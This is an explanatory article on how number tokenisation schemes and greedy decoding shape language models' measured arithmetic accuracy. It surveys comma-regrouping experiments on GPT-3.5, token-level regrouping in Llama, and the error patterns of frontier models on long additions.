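# How Tokenisation and Greedy Decoding Affect Measured Arithmetic Accuracy in Language Models

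## How language models read, write and are scored on numbers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A program then picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Researchers often test these models on arithmetic, because sums are easy to generate and each has exactly one right answer. They usually report only the percentage of sums the model got right.

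A language model's score on a set of arithmetic questions depends on its tokeniser and decoding rule as well as on how well it calculates. The tokeniser is the fixed procedure that turns text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. It determines, for example, whether the model receives the number 8302080 as three tokens or seven. The decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into an answer. A common choice for arithmetic is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

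The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, an example from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), shows where each setting takes effect.

### From digits to tokens

A tokeniser has a vocabulary, a numbered list of tokens that in current models often has more than a hundred thousand entries. It splits text into these tokens and passes their ID numbers to the model, which keeps a learned vector for each token. The entry for 830 does not record that its digits are 8, 3 and 0, or that 831 comes next. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) points out that the model learns these vectors independently of the values they stand for, and has to learn the arithmetic relations between those values from context.

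Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE). The procedure starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text. It adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token and merges that pair wherever it occurs. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To split new text, the tokeniser applies the merges in the order it learned them.

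For example, consider a tokeniser that learns its merges from just four numbers, 2019, 2020, 2024 and 1990. The most common pair is 2-0, which occurs four times, so 20 becomes a token. The most common remaining pair is 1-9, which occurs twice, so 19 becomes a token. If merging stops there, the tokeniser splits 8302080 into 8, 3, 0, 20, 8, 0 and 3529456 into seven single digits. The thousands and hundreds digits share a token in the first number but have separate tokens in the second.

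Real vocabularies have the same problem on a larger scale. Singh and Strouse examined the tokeniser of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and found no clear pattern in which three-digit strings had their own token. For example, 710 might have one while 711 did not. Four-digit numbers were split in several different ways. According to a blog post by Buckley (2024), the years from 1930 to 2020 had their own tokens, as did common values such as 10000. This is expected from a procedure that chooses tokens by their frequency in text, without regard to place value.

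Developers can prevent this with pre-tokenisation, a step applied before BPE. As *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes, a fixed pattern first splits the text into segments, and BPE then merges only within each segment. A pattern that isolates every digit produces digit-level tokenisation, while one that takes up to three digits at a time from the front of a number, as the GPT-4o pattern does, produces left-to-right grouping.

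Right-to-left grouping needs slightly more work because the position of the first cut depends on the number's length. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) first used a pattern that looks ahead to the end of the number, but it could take minutes to tokenise a single sample with very long runs of digits. Their replacement caps digit runs at 510 characters, splits off a leading group of one or two digits where needed, and cuts the rest into groups of three.

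The rule only sets an upper limit on token length. Meister trained tokenisers with BPE and with UnigramLM, a different vocabulary-building algorithm, under the same right-to-left rule. The BPE vocabulary filled up with three-digit tokens, while the UnigramLM vocabulary contained only single-digit number tokens, though the rule allowed longer ones. Testing a tokeniser on some numbers is therefore a safer way to find out how it splits them than relying on its rule.

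Here is the sum under each scheme, with spaces marking the cuts:

| Scheme | 8302080 | 3529456 | 11831536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular BPE (the toy above) | 8 3 0 20 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 |
| Digit-level | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 3 5 2 9 4 5 6 | 1 1 8 3 1 5 3 6 |
| Left-to-right threes | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Right-to-left threes | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

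In the bottom row, the tokens add up column by column: 080 + 456 = 536, then 302 + 529 = 831, then 8 + 3 = 11. Left-to-right grouping loses this alignment because the answer is one digit longer than the inputs, which shifts its token boundaries by one place relative to theirs. The last input tokens, 0 and 6, hold only units, while the last answer token, 36, holds tens and units. No output token is the sum of the two input tokens above it, even allowing for a carry.

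The schemes also produce different numbers of tokens: the three numbers take 22 when split into single digits and 9 when split into groups of three. *How long is a piece of string?*, an empirical comparison of tokenisers, concludes more generally that token counts are not comparable across models. A test that caps answers at a fixed number of tokens can therefore allow some models longer answers than others.

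### Which models use which split

In early 2024, Singh and Strouse listed how eleven models and model families tokenise numbers. Irregular BPE was still common, used by GPT-3, GPT-J, Gopher, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1 and the first OLMo. Most later models split numbers into either single digits or groups of up to three digits. Dutulescu and colleagues report that Qwen, Google's PaLM and the early Llama models use single digits, while OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llama models have a token for every one-, two- and three-digit number.

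Anyone can check how an open model splits numbers into tokens. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 splits numbers mostly digit by digit and Olmo 3 mainly into groups of three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that gaining a digit, from 99 to 100, adds a token in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but not in Llama 3, where both numbers are single tokens. Mistral and Phi also add a leading-space token, so 99 takes up three tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) also sorts several open model families by how they split numbers.

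It is harder to determine how Claude and Gemini split numbers into tokens, because outsiders have to infer it from token counts and cut-off replies. Buckley did this for Claude 3, and Bie, Dick and colleagues did it for later models in *AI-rithmetic* (2026).

| Family | Earlier versions | Later versions | Basis for the later entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3: irregular BPE | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5: left-to-right threes | Published tokeniser; Singh and Strouse, Bie and colleagues |
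| Llama (Meta) | 1 and 2: single digits | 3: left-to-right threes | Open model; Buckley |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | First version: irregular BPE | 2: multi-digit tokens; 3: mainly threes, direction not stated | Open models; Baeumel and colleagues, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2: single digits | 3: single digits | Open model; *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* |
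| Gemma (Google) | 2: single digits | 3: single digits | Published tokeniser; Bie and colleagues |
| Mistral, Phi | Mistral (2023): single digits | Single digits | Open models; *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* |
| Trinity (Arcee) | None | Large: right-to-left threes | Developer's report; Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.1: irregular BPE | 3: right-to-left threes; Opus 4.1: threes, direction unknown | Undisclosed; inferred by Buckley and by Bie and colleagues |
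| Gemini (Google) | 1.5 Pro: left-to-right threes, per Buckley | 2.5: single digits | Inferred by Bie and colleagues |

The two Gemini entries differ, so either Google changed the scheme between versions or one entry is wrong. Developers do change schemes. Meta, for example, switched from single digits to groups of three between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Older models in a family are therefore a poor guide to how the newest one splits numbers.

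### From probabilities to an answer

Suppose a model with left-to-right groups has read the sum up to the equals sign. It now produces a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. Changing the temperature changes how far the most likely token is ahead of the others, but not the ranking of the tokens. For example, if the model's own distribution is 60% for 118 (the correct first token), 30% for 117 and 10% for 119, the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2.

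As the temperature T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software conventionally handles temperature 0 by skipping the random draw and taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding outputs 118, and the model runs again with 118 added to the text. If the remaining steps are also correct, it then outputs 315, 36 and a token that ends the answer. A digit-level model needs eight runs to write the same number, plus one for the ending token.

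The alternative to greedy decoding is to draw each token at random according to its probability. A score based on one sampled answer per question is noisy, so evaluators sample several answers to each question and calculate the average share that is correct, called the sampled accuracy. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), for instance, compares a single greedy answer per question with sets of 8, 16 or 32 sampled ones.

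Sampled accuracy can be higher or lower than the greedy score. If a model produces the right complete answer to a question in 60% of draws, and greedy decoding also produces it, the greedy score for that question is 1 and the sampled accuracy is 0.6. If the right answer turns up in 40% of draws but greedy decoding produces a wrong one, the greedy score is 0 and the sampled accuracy is 0.4. Greedy decoding therefore scores higher than sampling on a test made up of questions like the first, and lower on one made up of questions like the second.

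### Scoring the answer

Most arithmetic tests score by exact match, so an answer counts only if every digit is right. In the running example, 11831546 scores zero, just as 7 would. Longer answers are more likely to be marked wrong because they have more digits to get right. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 92% of eight-digit answers right and about 82% of twenty-digit ones.

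An evaluator has to find the answer in the model's reply before checking it, and methods vary. Bie and colleagues delete all commas and then take the string of digits closest to the correct sum. If the correct sum is 1234, they accept a reply that first gives 1234 but ends with 9999 as its answer. They describe the test as lenient, and it mostly is, but it rejects "1 234" because of the space, so a model can lose points for how it formats numbers.

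### What a difference in scores can mean

Suppose model A scores 95% on seven-digit addition and model B scores 80%, but A splits numbers into single digits and B splits them into groups of three from the left. The difference in tokenisers is a confound because it could by itself account for some or all of the gap, so the scores don't establish that A is better at adding. If the tester also ran A greedily and B at temperature 1, decoding is a second confound, and the scores alone cannot separate the effects of tokenisation, decoding and skill.

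Researchers routinely compare digit-level models with multi-digit ones. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split numbers, and 83 made this kind of comparison without mentioning the difference. The survey doesn't show how many of those papers reached a wrong conclusion, and Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be very small in some of them.

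Tokenisation can also be confounded with number length within a single model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model whose accuracy collapsed when problems reached four digits. Its BPE tokeniser had single tokens for many two- and three-digit numbers but split four-digit numbers irregularly, so the collapse could reflect the change in token format, a failure to generalise to longer numbers, or both. The paper identifies tokenisation as a plausible confound but does not resolve the question, and its results come from one training run per configuration.

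Digit-level tokenisation makes each digit a separate token, while character-level tokenisation does this for every character, including letters. Both split 8302080 into seven tokens, but the word "Calculate" becomes nine tokens in a character-level model and typically one or two in a digit-level model. Their vocabularies also differ in size. *TokSuite* (2025) lists 259 tokens for ByT5, which works on bytes, and more than 256,000 for models such as Aya. If a character-level model does well at arithmetic, the reason may be its separate digits or some other effect of processing text letter by letter.

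Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) tested models with character-level input and greedy decoding in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. They generated two million training questions for each type of school mathematics problem, written in an alphabet of 95 characters. The models read each question one character at a time and wrote the answer the same way, always outputting the most probable next character. An answer scored 1 if every character matched the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The best of six architectures, a Transformer with 30 million parameters, averaged 76% on questions like those in training and 50% on harder ones, such as those with larger numbers.

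Because all six architectures shared the same alphabet and decoding rule, neither setting can explain the differences between them. The experiment also cannot show how much either setting contributed to the 76%, because both were fixed. Punctuation could affect the scores too. One trained Transformer correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was missing.

A model trained on one way of splitting numbers can be given numbers split another way afterwards. Llama 2 was trained throughout on numbers split into single digits, and changing that would mean retraining it. For any text, a tokeniser normally produces one particular split, called the canonical tokenisation, which is the form in which the text ordinarily appeared in training. With an open model, an evaluator can bypass the tokeniser and feed in a different sequence of tokens that spells the same number.

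GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accept only text, so Singh and Strouse used commas to control how numbers were split into tokens. No token in those models' vocabulary mixes digits with commas, so 8,302,080 is always split into 8, 302 and 080, with commas in between. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on their addition problems from 75.6% to 97.8%. The gain measures how one trained model responds to a different presentation of the same sum, not how well the same network would have added if OpenAI had trained it on right-to-left groups, or on single digits, from the start.

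Singh and Strouse write that finding that out would require training the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only how numbers are split. They considered this too expensive for academic researchers and also saw a problem with the comparison. Three-digit tokens hold more text than shorter ones, so if every model trains on the same number of tokens, the model with longer tokens trains on more data.

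## Changing how digits are grouped for a trained model

An evaluator who cannot retrain a model can still change how it groups digits by inserting commas into the numbers, as Singh and Strouse did. They ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024 on OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced, so the scores are out of date. Their controls are still relevant because commas change more about a sum than how its digits are grouped.

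### Sums with and without commas

Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 add pairs of numbers with seven, eight or nine digits each. They chose these lengths because the tokeniser cuts every such number into exactly three tokens. They generated ten random sums for each of the nine ways to pair the lengths, 90 in all. Each question followed one to eight worked examples with the same format and number lengths. Decoding was greedy.

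With eight examples, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.6% (68 of 90) on plain sums and 97.8% (88 of 90) on sums with commas. GPT-4 from the same month scored 84.4% (76 of 90) and 98.9% (89 of 90). With one example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% on plain sums and 95.6% on sums with commas, so the extra examples helped the plain format more. Singh and Strouse used eight examples in most of their later tests, which gives the plain format its best chance of scoring well.

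### What else the commas might do

Commas make a number look more like ordinary printed text. They also add tokens, and they change how the model writes its answer. Any of these could raise the score without the grouping mattering at all, so Singh and Strouse varied them separately. This is how the running sum looks in each version of the test:

| Version | Question | Answer format in the examples |
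|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8302080+3529456= | 11831536 |
| Commas from the right | 8,302,080+3,529,456= | 11,831,536 |
| Another separator | 8#302#080+3#529#456= | 11#831#536 |
| Commas from the left | 830,208,0+352,945,6= | 118,315,36 |
| Extra spaces | 8302080 + 3529456 = | 11831536 |
| Answer format alone | 8302080+3529456= | 11,831,536 |
| Repeat, then answer | 8302080+3529456= | 8,302,080+3,529,456=11,831,536 |

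People usually write long numbers with commas, so a model's training data may contain far more sums in that form. To test whether this familiarity affected accuracy, Singh and Strouse replaced the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash sign. GPT-3.5 did about as well with these separators as with commas, even though hardly anyone writes numbers like 8#302#080.

The extra tokens that commas add could also explain the improvement. The network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer prompt and answer give it more computation. Commas placed every three digits from the left add just as many tokens as commas placed from the right, but they keep the left-to-right groups. They did not recover the lost accuracy and often made it worse. GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number such as 830,208,0, as if the short last group were a typing mistake.

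That control also has a weakness, since writing a number as 830,208,0 is unusual and might cancel out a benefit from the extra tokens. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs avoids this problem. The spaces lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, close to the comma version's 247, but accuracy again stayed far below that of the comma version. The spaces add tokens only to the prompt and the left-hand commas add tokens to the answer, so the two controls cover both places where extra computation could help.

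Examples with commas also prompt the model to answer with commas, so the improvement might come only from how the answer is grouped. To test this, Singh and Strouse left the questions plain and put commas only in the example answers. Accuracy improved much less than when the model first rewrote the question with commas. They also tried questions with commas and plain answers. After one example, GPT-3.5 used the requested format in only 13.3% of cases and mostly answered with commas anyway. After eight examples, it used the requested format in 98.9% of cases, but its accuracy was lower. For GPT-3.5, regrouping only the question or only the answer did not produce the full improvement.

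In the last version, the examples showed the model repeating the question with commas added before answering it. GPT-3.5 then did nearly as well as when the original question had commas. The model could therefore recover the number from left-to-right tokens, working out that 830, 208 and 0 meant 8,302,080, but it did not use this ability when it answered directly. So tokenisation is likely to affect scores more on tests that allow only the final answer than on tests that let the model write out its working.

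### Answers with an extra digit

Singh and Strouse noticed that many of the mistakes on plain sums came from problems like the running example, where the answer has more digits than either addend. To check this, they built a larger set of 1,300 problems, with 100 for each of 13 combinations of addend and answer lengths. The answer has more digits than either addend in 400 of these problems, and as many digits as the longer addend in the other 900.

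With left-to-right grouping, GPT-3.5 made 56 mistakes on the 900 problems, an accuracy of about 94%, but answered only 33 of the other 400 correctly (8.25%). When commas grouped the digits from the right, it made only 25 mistakes on all 1,300 problems.

The original 75.6% is therefore an average of two very different scores. If the digits are drawn uniformly, about 20 of the 90 sums in the first test should have had an answer longer than both addends, and GPT-3.5 got 22 of the 90 wrong. The size of the tokenisation effect depends on how often a test includes such sums, so a test that always paired a nine-digit number with a seven-digit one would have shown almost no effect.

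The running sum shows what goes wrong. Adding it in left-to-right groups gives these partial results:

| Input groups | Sum, with any carry | Where its digits go in the answer 118 315 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 830 + 352 | 1183 | 118 is the first token; 3 starts the second |
| 208 + 945 | 1153 (the leading 1 carries) | 15 completes the second token; 3 starts the third |
| 0 + 6 | 6 | 6 completes the third token |

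The first pair of groups produces four digits, but the first answer token holds only three. The fourth digit goes into the next token, along with two digits from a different pair of groups. If the answer had stayed at seven digits, each pair of groups would have filled exactly one token.

Apart from two malformed answers, every wrong answer GPT-3.5 gave among the 400 had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. On the running sum, a typical mistake would be 11871536 instead of 11831536. Sometimes later digits were wrong too.

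The model's probabilities suggest that it was guessing. Singh and Strouse measured their entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over possible tokens. On these problems the entropy was at least 2.06 whether the answer was right or wrong, compared with 2.30 for an even spread over ten tokens. The 8.25% accuracy is also close to the 10% expected from guessing one digit. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model could predict the last two digits of the second token but picked the first more or less at random, with a slight bias towards values near the correct one.

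The results gave little support to two other explanations. GPT-3.5's accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries, although sums with more carries are harder for people. The model also did not simply substitute tokens that are more common in text. In its left-to-right errors, the wrong token was more common than the right one 56% of the time, only a little above chance.

The groups do not always have to line up, though. In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the two addends have different lengths, so their left-to-right groups cover different place values. For example, 83020801 becomes 830, 208, 01 and 3529456 becomes 352, 945, 6, so the 830 counts hundred-thousands while the 352 counts ten-thousands. Even if all 56 mistakes fell among those 600 problems, GPT-3.5 got more than 90% of them right. It evidently coped with misaligned addends as long as the answer was grouped like one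 of them. Its accuracy collapsed when the answer's grouping matched neither. Singh and Strouse did not have access to the network's internals and did not determine the mechanism.

Most of the remaining mistakes were much smaller. With right-to-left grouping, 24 of the 25 wrong answers were off by one in a single digit, as were 53 of the 56 wrong answers on the easier left-to-right problems. Nearly all of these errors were in the last digit of a token. Carries are the natural explanation. In the right-to-left version of the running sum, the model writes 831 before 536, so it has to choose the final 1 before writing the sum of 080 and 456. If it wrongly adds a carry from that sum, it writes 832. In these cases the model always ranked the correct token second, so its choice was effectively between two answers.

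The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same gap between plain sums and sums with commas. The gap was much smaller in the June version of GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo that November. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models overcome the problem better and that Turbo was a smaller model, but they could not confirm this because OpenAI had not published the sizes.

### Changing the tokens directly

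With an open model, researchers can regroup digits without inserting commas. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) bypassed the tokeniser of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fed the model their own token sequences. They tested it on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, such as 8492079913 + 4877278482. The tokeniser normally splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, the model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

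This is a cleaner test than the comma method. The text is identical in both conditions, each number takes four tokens either way, and every token is already familiar to the model, so familiar punctuation and extra computation cannot explain the gain. The result also fits what happened with GPT-3.5, since about 60% of random ten-digit additions have an eleven-digit answer, which creates the same mismatch.

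But Zheng and colleagues report that models generally reply in canonical tokens no matter how the prompt is split. If Llama did so here, it began its answer to the example with 133, not 13, and the answer's digit groups still didn't line up with those in the regrouped question. The whole gain would then come from regrouping the question, which was not enough for GPT-3.5. The two models may differ, or Llama may have used the new grouping in its answers too. We can't tell which from the reported scores, because they combine addition with subtraction and answers of every length.

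### Why character-level input lowered scores

Zheng and colleagues also tried character-level input and random splits, which cut the usual tokens into smaller ones at random. One of their 20 benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems told as short stories. Scores fell for all three instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Canonical | Random split | Character-level | Loss with characters |
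|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.3% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% | 16.0 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 50.8% | 38.1% | 35.8 points |

An unfamiliar digit grouping nearly doubled Llama's score on one kind of maths and cut it by a fifth on another. These results are compatible because the two tests changed different things.

In the GSM8K test, character-level input mostly changed how words were tokenised. The Qwen models already read each digit as a separate token, as Dutulescu and colleagues note, so their numbers were unaffected and Qwen's 8.5-point loss must have come from the rest of the text. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 use multi-digit tokens, according to Baeumel and colleagues, so the tokenisation of both words and longer numbers changed for them. Their losses are larger, but these scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the digits.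 OLMo 2 also lost far more than Llama 3 on many benchmarks unrelated to maths.

Better digit grouping can also do little to improve accuracy on GSM8K, because the benchmark's numbers are mostly short and Llama's tokeniser encodes any number up to 999 as a single token, whichever end the grouping starts from. The ten-digit sums, by contrast, have long numbers and hardly any words.

Zheng and colleagues varied how finely text was split by randomly skipping some of the merges in byte-pair encoding. On average, models scored lower the more tokens a split used compared with the canonical one. Right-to-left grouping adds no tokens to a ten-digit number, while character-level input adds many to ordinary words. An unfamiliar split thus seems to be harder for a model to handle the finer it is, and it improves accuracy only if it also makes part of the task easier.

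Even splitting text into single characters sometimes improves accuracy. It raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters in a string from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. Counting letters is easier when each letter is a separate token. The larger gain on code is harder to explain, and Zheng and colleagues suggest only that the model may have had more direct access to the spelling.

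Zheng and colleagues used only right-to-left groups of three for the ten-digit sums. Splitting those numbers into single digits, without changing how the words are tokenised, would connect the two results. It would show whether Llama can use single-digit tokens in long numbers, which it was not trained to do.

### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Across the 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5 kept 90.8% of its usual performance with character-level input, Llama-3.1 kept 79.4% and OLMo-2 kept 62.0%. These results are surprising because the models' training would rarely or never have included words split into letters.

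All three models are instruction-tuned, meaning that after learning to continue text they were trained further on requests paired with good replies. Zheng and colleagues also gave general requests, split into characters, to the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 base models, which lack this further training. The replies were full of strings like "haviin" and "hoome". At best, 32% of the words in a base model's replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. The ability to answer such requests appeared with supervised fine-tuning, the first step of instruction tuning.

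To find out which part of that step was responsible, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. With the normal procedure, 79% of the words in its replies were on the common-word list. When they removed the markers that separate the request from the reply, this fell to 7%. A simple "Question" and "Answer" template worked about as well as the original markers, so the exact format didn't matter. Keeping the markers but splitting ordinary passages into a fake request and reply gave only 18%, so the model needed both real requests and a clear boundary after them.

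Zheng and colleagues argue that both base and instruction-tuned models recognise the words but treat the unusual splitting as bad spelling. The Llama 3.1 base model correctly repeated words split into characters 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 92.0% of the time. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair, one misspelled but tokenised normally and the other correct but split into characters, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A base model carries on with the apparent misspellings because it continues text in the style it finds, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in clean prose even when the request is messy.

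This is a reason to be careful about regrouping digits when testing a base model's arithmetic, since a low score might reflect garbled output rather than poor addition. But the evidence comes from ordinary requests split into characters. A number split into right-to-left groups of three looks much less like a spelling mistake, so a base model might handle it without trouble.

### Tests on newer models

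Several 2026 papers test parts of this on models released in 2024 and 2025, though none repeats either experiment exactly. GPT-5 still shows an effect of three-digit grouping. Bie and colleagues found that it is more accurate when the numbers' length in digits is a multiple of three.

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, the closest follow-up to the comma method, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic expressions both plainly and in six national number formats. The expressions covered all four operations, with whole numbers and decimals of up to eight digits. The large models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, sampled at a temperature of 0.3. With the usual English format, where commas mark thousands, some of the models did at least as well as on plain numbers. This agrees with the direction of the earlier result, but there is no sign of a jump from 76% to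 98%. Many of the numbers were short, so there were fewer digits for commas to regroup.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and did badly on formatted numbers of every kind. Its tokeniser makes each digit a separate token, so commas add tokens without changing how the digits are grouped. That would explain why formatting didn't help, but not why the model did so badly. Reddy and colleagues suggest digit-level tokenisation as one possible factor, but plain numbers are tokenised the same way, so something about the formatting itself must also be involved.

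Their results also qualify the finding that any separator works. In a regression that pooled models and prompts, replacing the comma with a thin space cut the odds of a correct answer to a little over a third, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 get the same digit groups either way. Some of that loss comes from prompts that required the answer in the same unusual format, where a correct sum in the wrong format counted as an error. The main difference from the 2023 experiment is probably the number of examples in the prompt. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 up to eight, which taught it what the hash signs meant, while most prompts in the newer study had none. Adding just two examples improved accuracy in the unfamiliar formats by 20% to 60%. An evaluator who uses separators without examples therefore tests familiarity with the format as well as the grouping of digits.

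In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) extended Zheng and colleagues' work on character-level input to 27 languages. On MGSM, a translated version of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 49% of its usual score across languages when given character-level input, compared with about 20% in the earlier English-only test. Qwen3-8B lost 22% and Gemma-3-12B lost 18%. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 already use single digits, and MGSM keeps the digits 0 to 9 in every language, so their losses must again come from how the words are split. Scores fell less in English than in most other languages, so robustness measured in English can be a misleading guide to multilingual tests. Fine-tuning on varied splits of the same text made the models less sensitive to tokenisation.

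*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) comes closest to the missing test of single digits. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct normally receives numbers mainly in groups of three digits. Dalton put a vertical bar between neighbouring digits of the addends, explained the notation in the prompt, and asked for the answer in the usual format. Accuracy on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers fell from 85.9% without bars to 56.3% with them. Accuracy also fell at two earlier training stages of the same model, from 81.6% to 62.5% and from 78.7% to 67.5%.

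The drop is large, but the comparison is loose because the two formats used different problems. Half of the plain problems had specially constructed carry patterns, which made some much easier than random sums and others harder. The bars are also an unusual format, as 830,208,0 was for GPT-3.5, and they split the question into single digits while the answer stayed in its normal groups. The scores do show that separating digits does not reliably improve a model trained on longer tokens. They are not evidence against training a model on single digits from the start. In small models trained that way, Baeumel and colleagues found that the tokens of the answer matter more than those of the question.

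## Signs of the tokeniser in the addition errors of frontier models

Regrouping digits tests a trained model on unusual input, but evaluators can also look for signs of the tokeniser in its errors on ordinary input. If the tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits, the model's accuracy might rise and fall in a three-digit cycle as the numbers get longer. If the model misaligns two numbers, they might be off by three places.

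Bie and colleagues at Google looked for signs of the tokeniser in models' addition errors in February 2026. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers of that length, which made 10,000 sums. The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer."

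The lenient grading rule accepts the correct sum anywhere in a reply, unless it is part of a longer string of digits, so formatting is unlikely to explain many of the failures.

Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. However, some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

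### Misalignment and close carries

A model makes a misalignment error when it adds two numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places. In the running example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 83020800 + 3529456 = 86550256. A model that answered with a number starting with 865502 would have made this error.

Bie and colleagues count a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits match the sum produced by shifting one addend up to ten places in either direction. They check only six digits because models tend to make further mistakes in later digits. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, a random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time.

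A close-carry error happens in a column that adds up to 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for carrying a 1. In 42 + 37 = 79, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 89. In 42 + 38 = 80, the units add up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes 70. The test uses only the leftmost wrong digit, and the column total includes any carry from further right.

These two error types explain most of each model's mistakes:

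| Model | Digits per token | Mistakes explained | Usual shift in misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three | 87.9% | Three places |
| GPT-4o | Up to three | 77.5% | Three places |
| GPT-5 | Up to three | 62.9% | Mixed, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 92.4% | One place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 60.4% | One place |
| Gemma 3 27B | One | 55.6% | One place |

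The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so a high figure doesn't mean the model made many mistakes. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

The last column is the most direct sign of the tokeniser. A model that misaligns the numbers by one token shifts one of them by one digit if each digit is a token, and by three if the tokens hold three digits. Five of the six models fit this pattern, and in those five the shift nearly always moved the first number to the left. Bie and colleagues suggest that this happens because people usually write the longer number first, so the models treat the first number as the longer one.

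### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when their number of digits was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers, and the difference was larger than the statistical noise. Its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. A nine-digit number becomes three full tokens, while a ten-digit number ends with a one-digit token and an eleven-digit number with a two-digit token. Bie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more likely to make mistakes when a number contains one of these shorter tokens.

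The mismatch that made GPT-3.5 fail in the comma experiments, where the answer's groups didn't line up with those of the inputs, can't account for this pattern. The sum of two random numbers of the same length is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whatever that length, so the mismatch should lower accuracy about equally at every length.

Lengths divisible by three might also help for another reason. At these lengths, cutting the digits into threes from the left or the right gives the same groups, so each input token is exactly one thousands group. If GPT-5 writes its answer with commas, or works in thousands groups before answering, the input tokens already match those groups. The published scores can't confirm this, because the grading removes commas before comparing answers.

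Bie and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the other models by applying a Fourier transform to the misalignment rate. The transform measures how strongly a series repeats at each interval. They found clear peaks at an interval of three digits for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and none for the three Google models.

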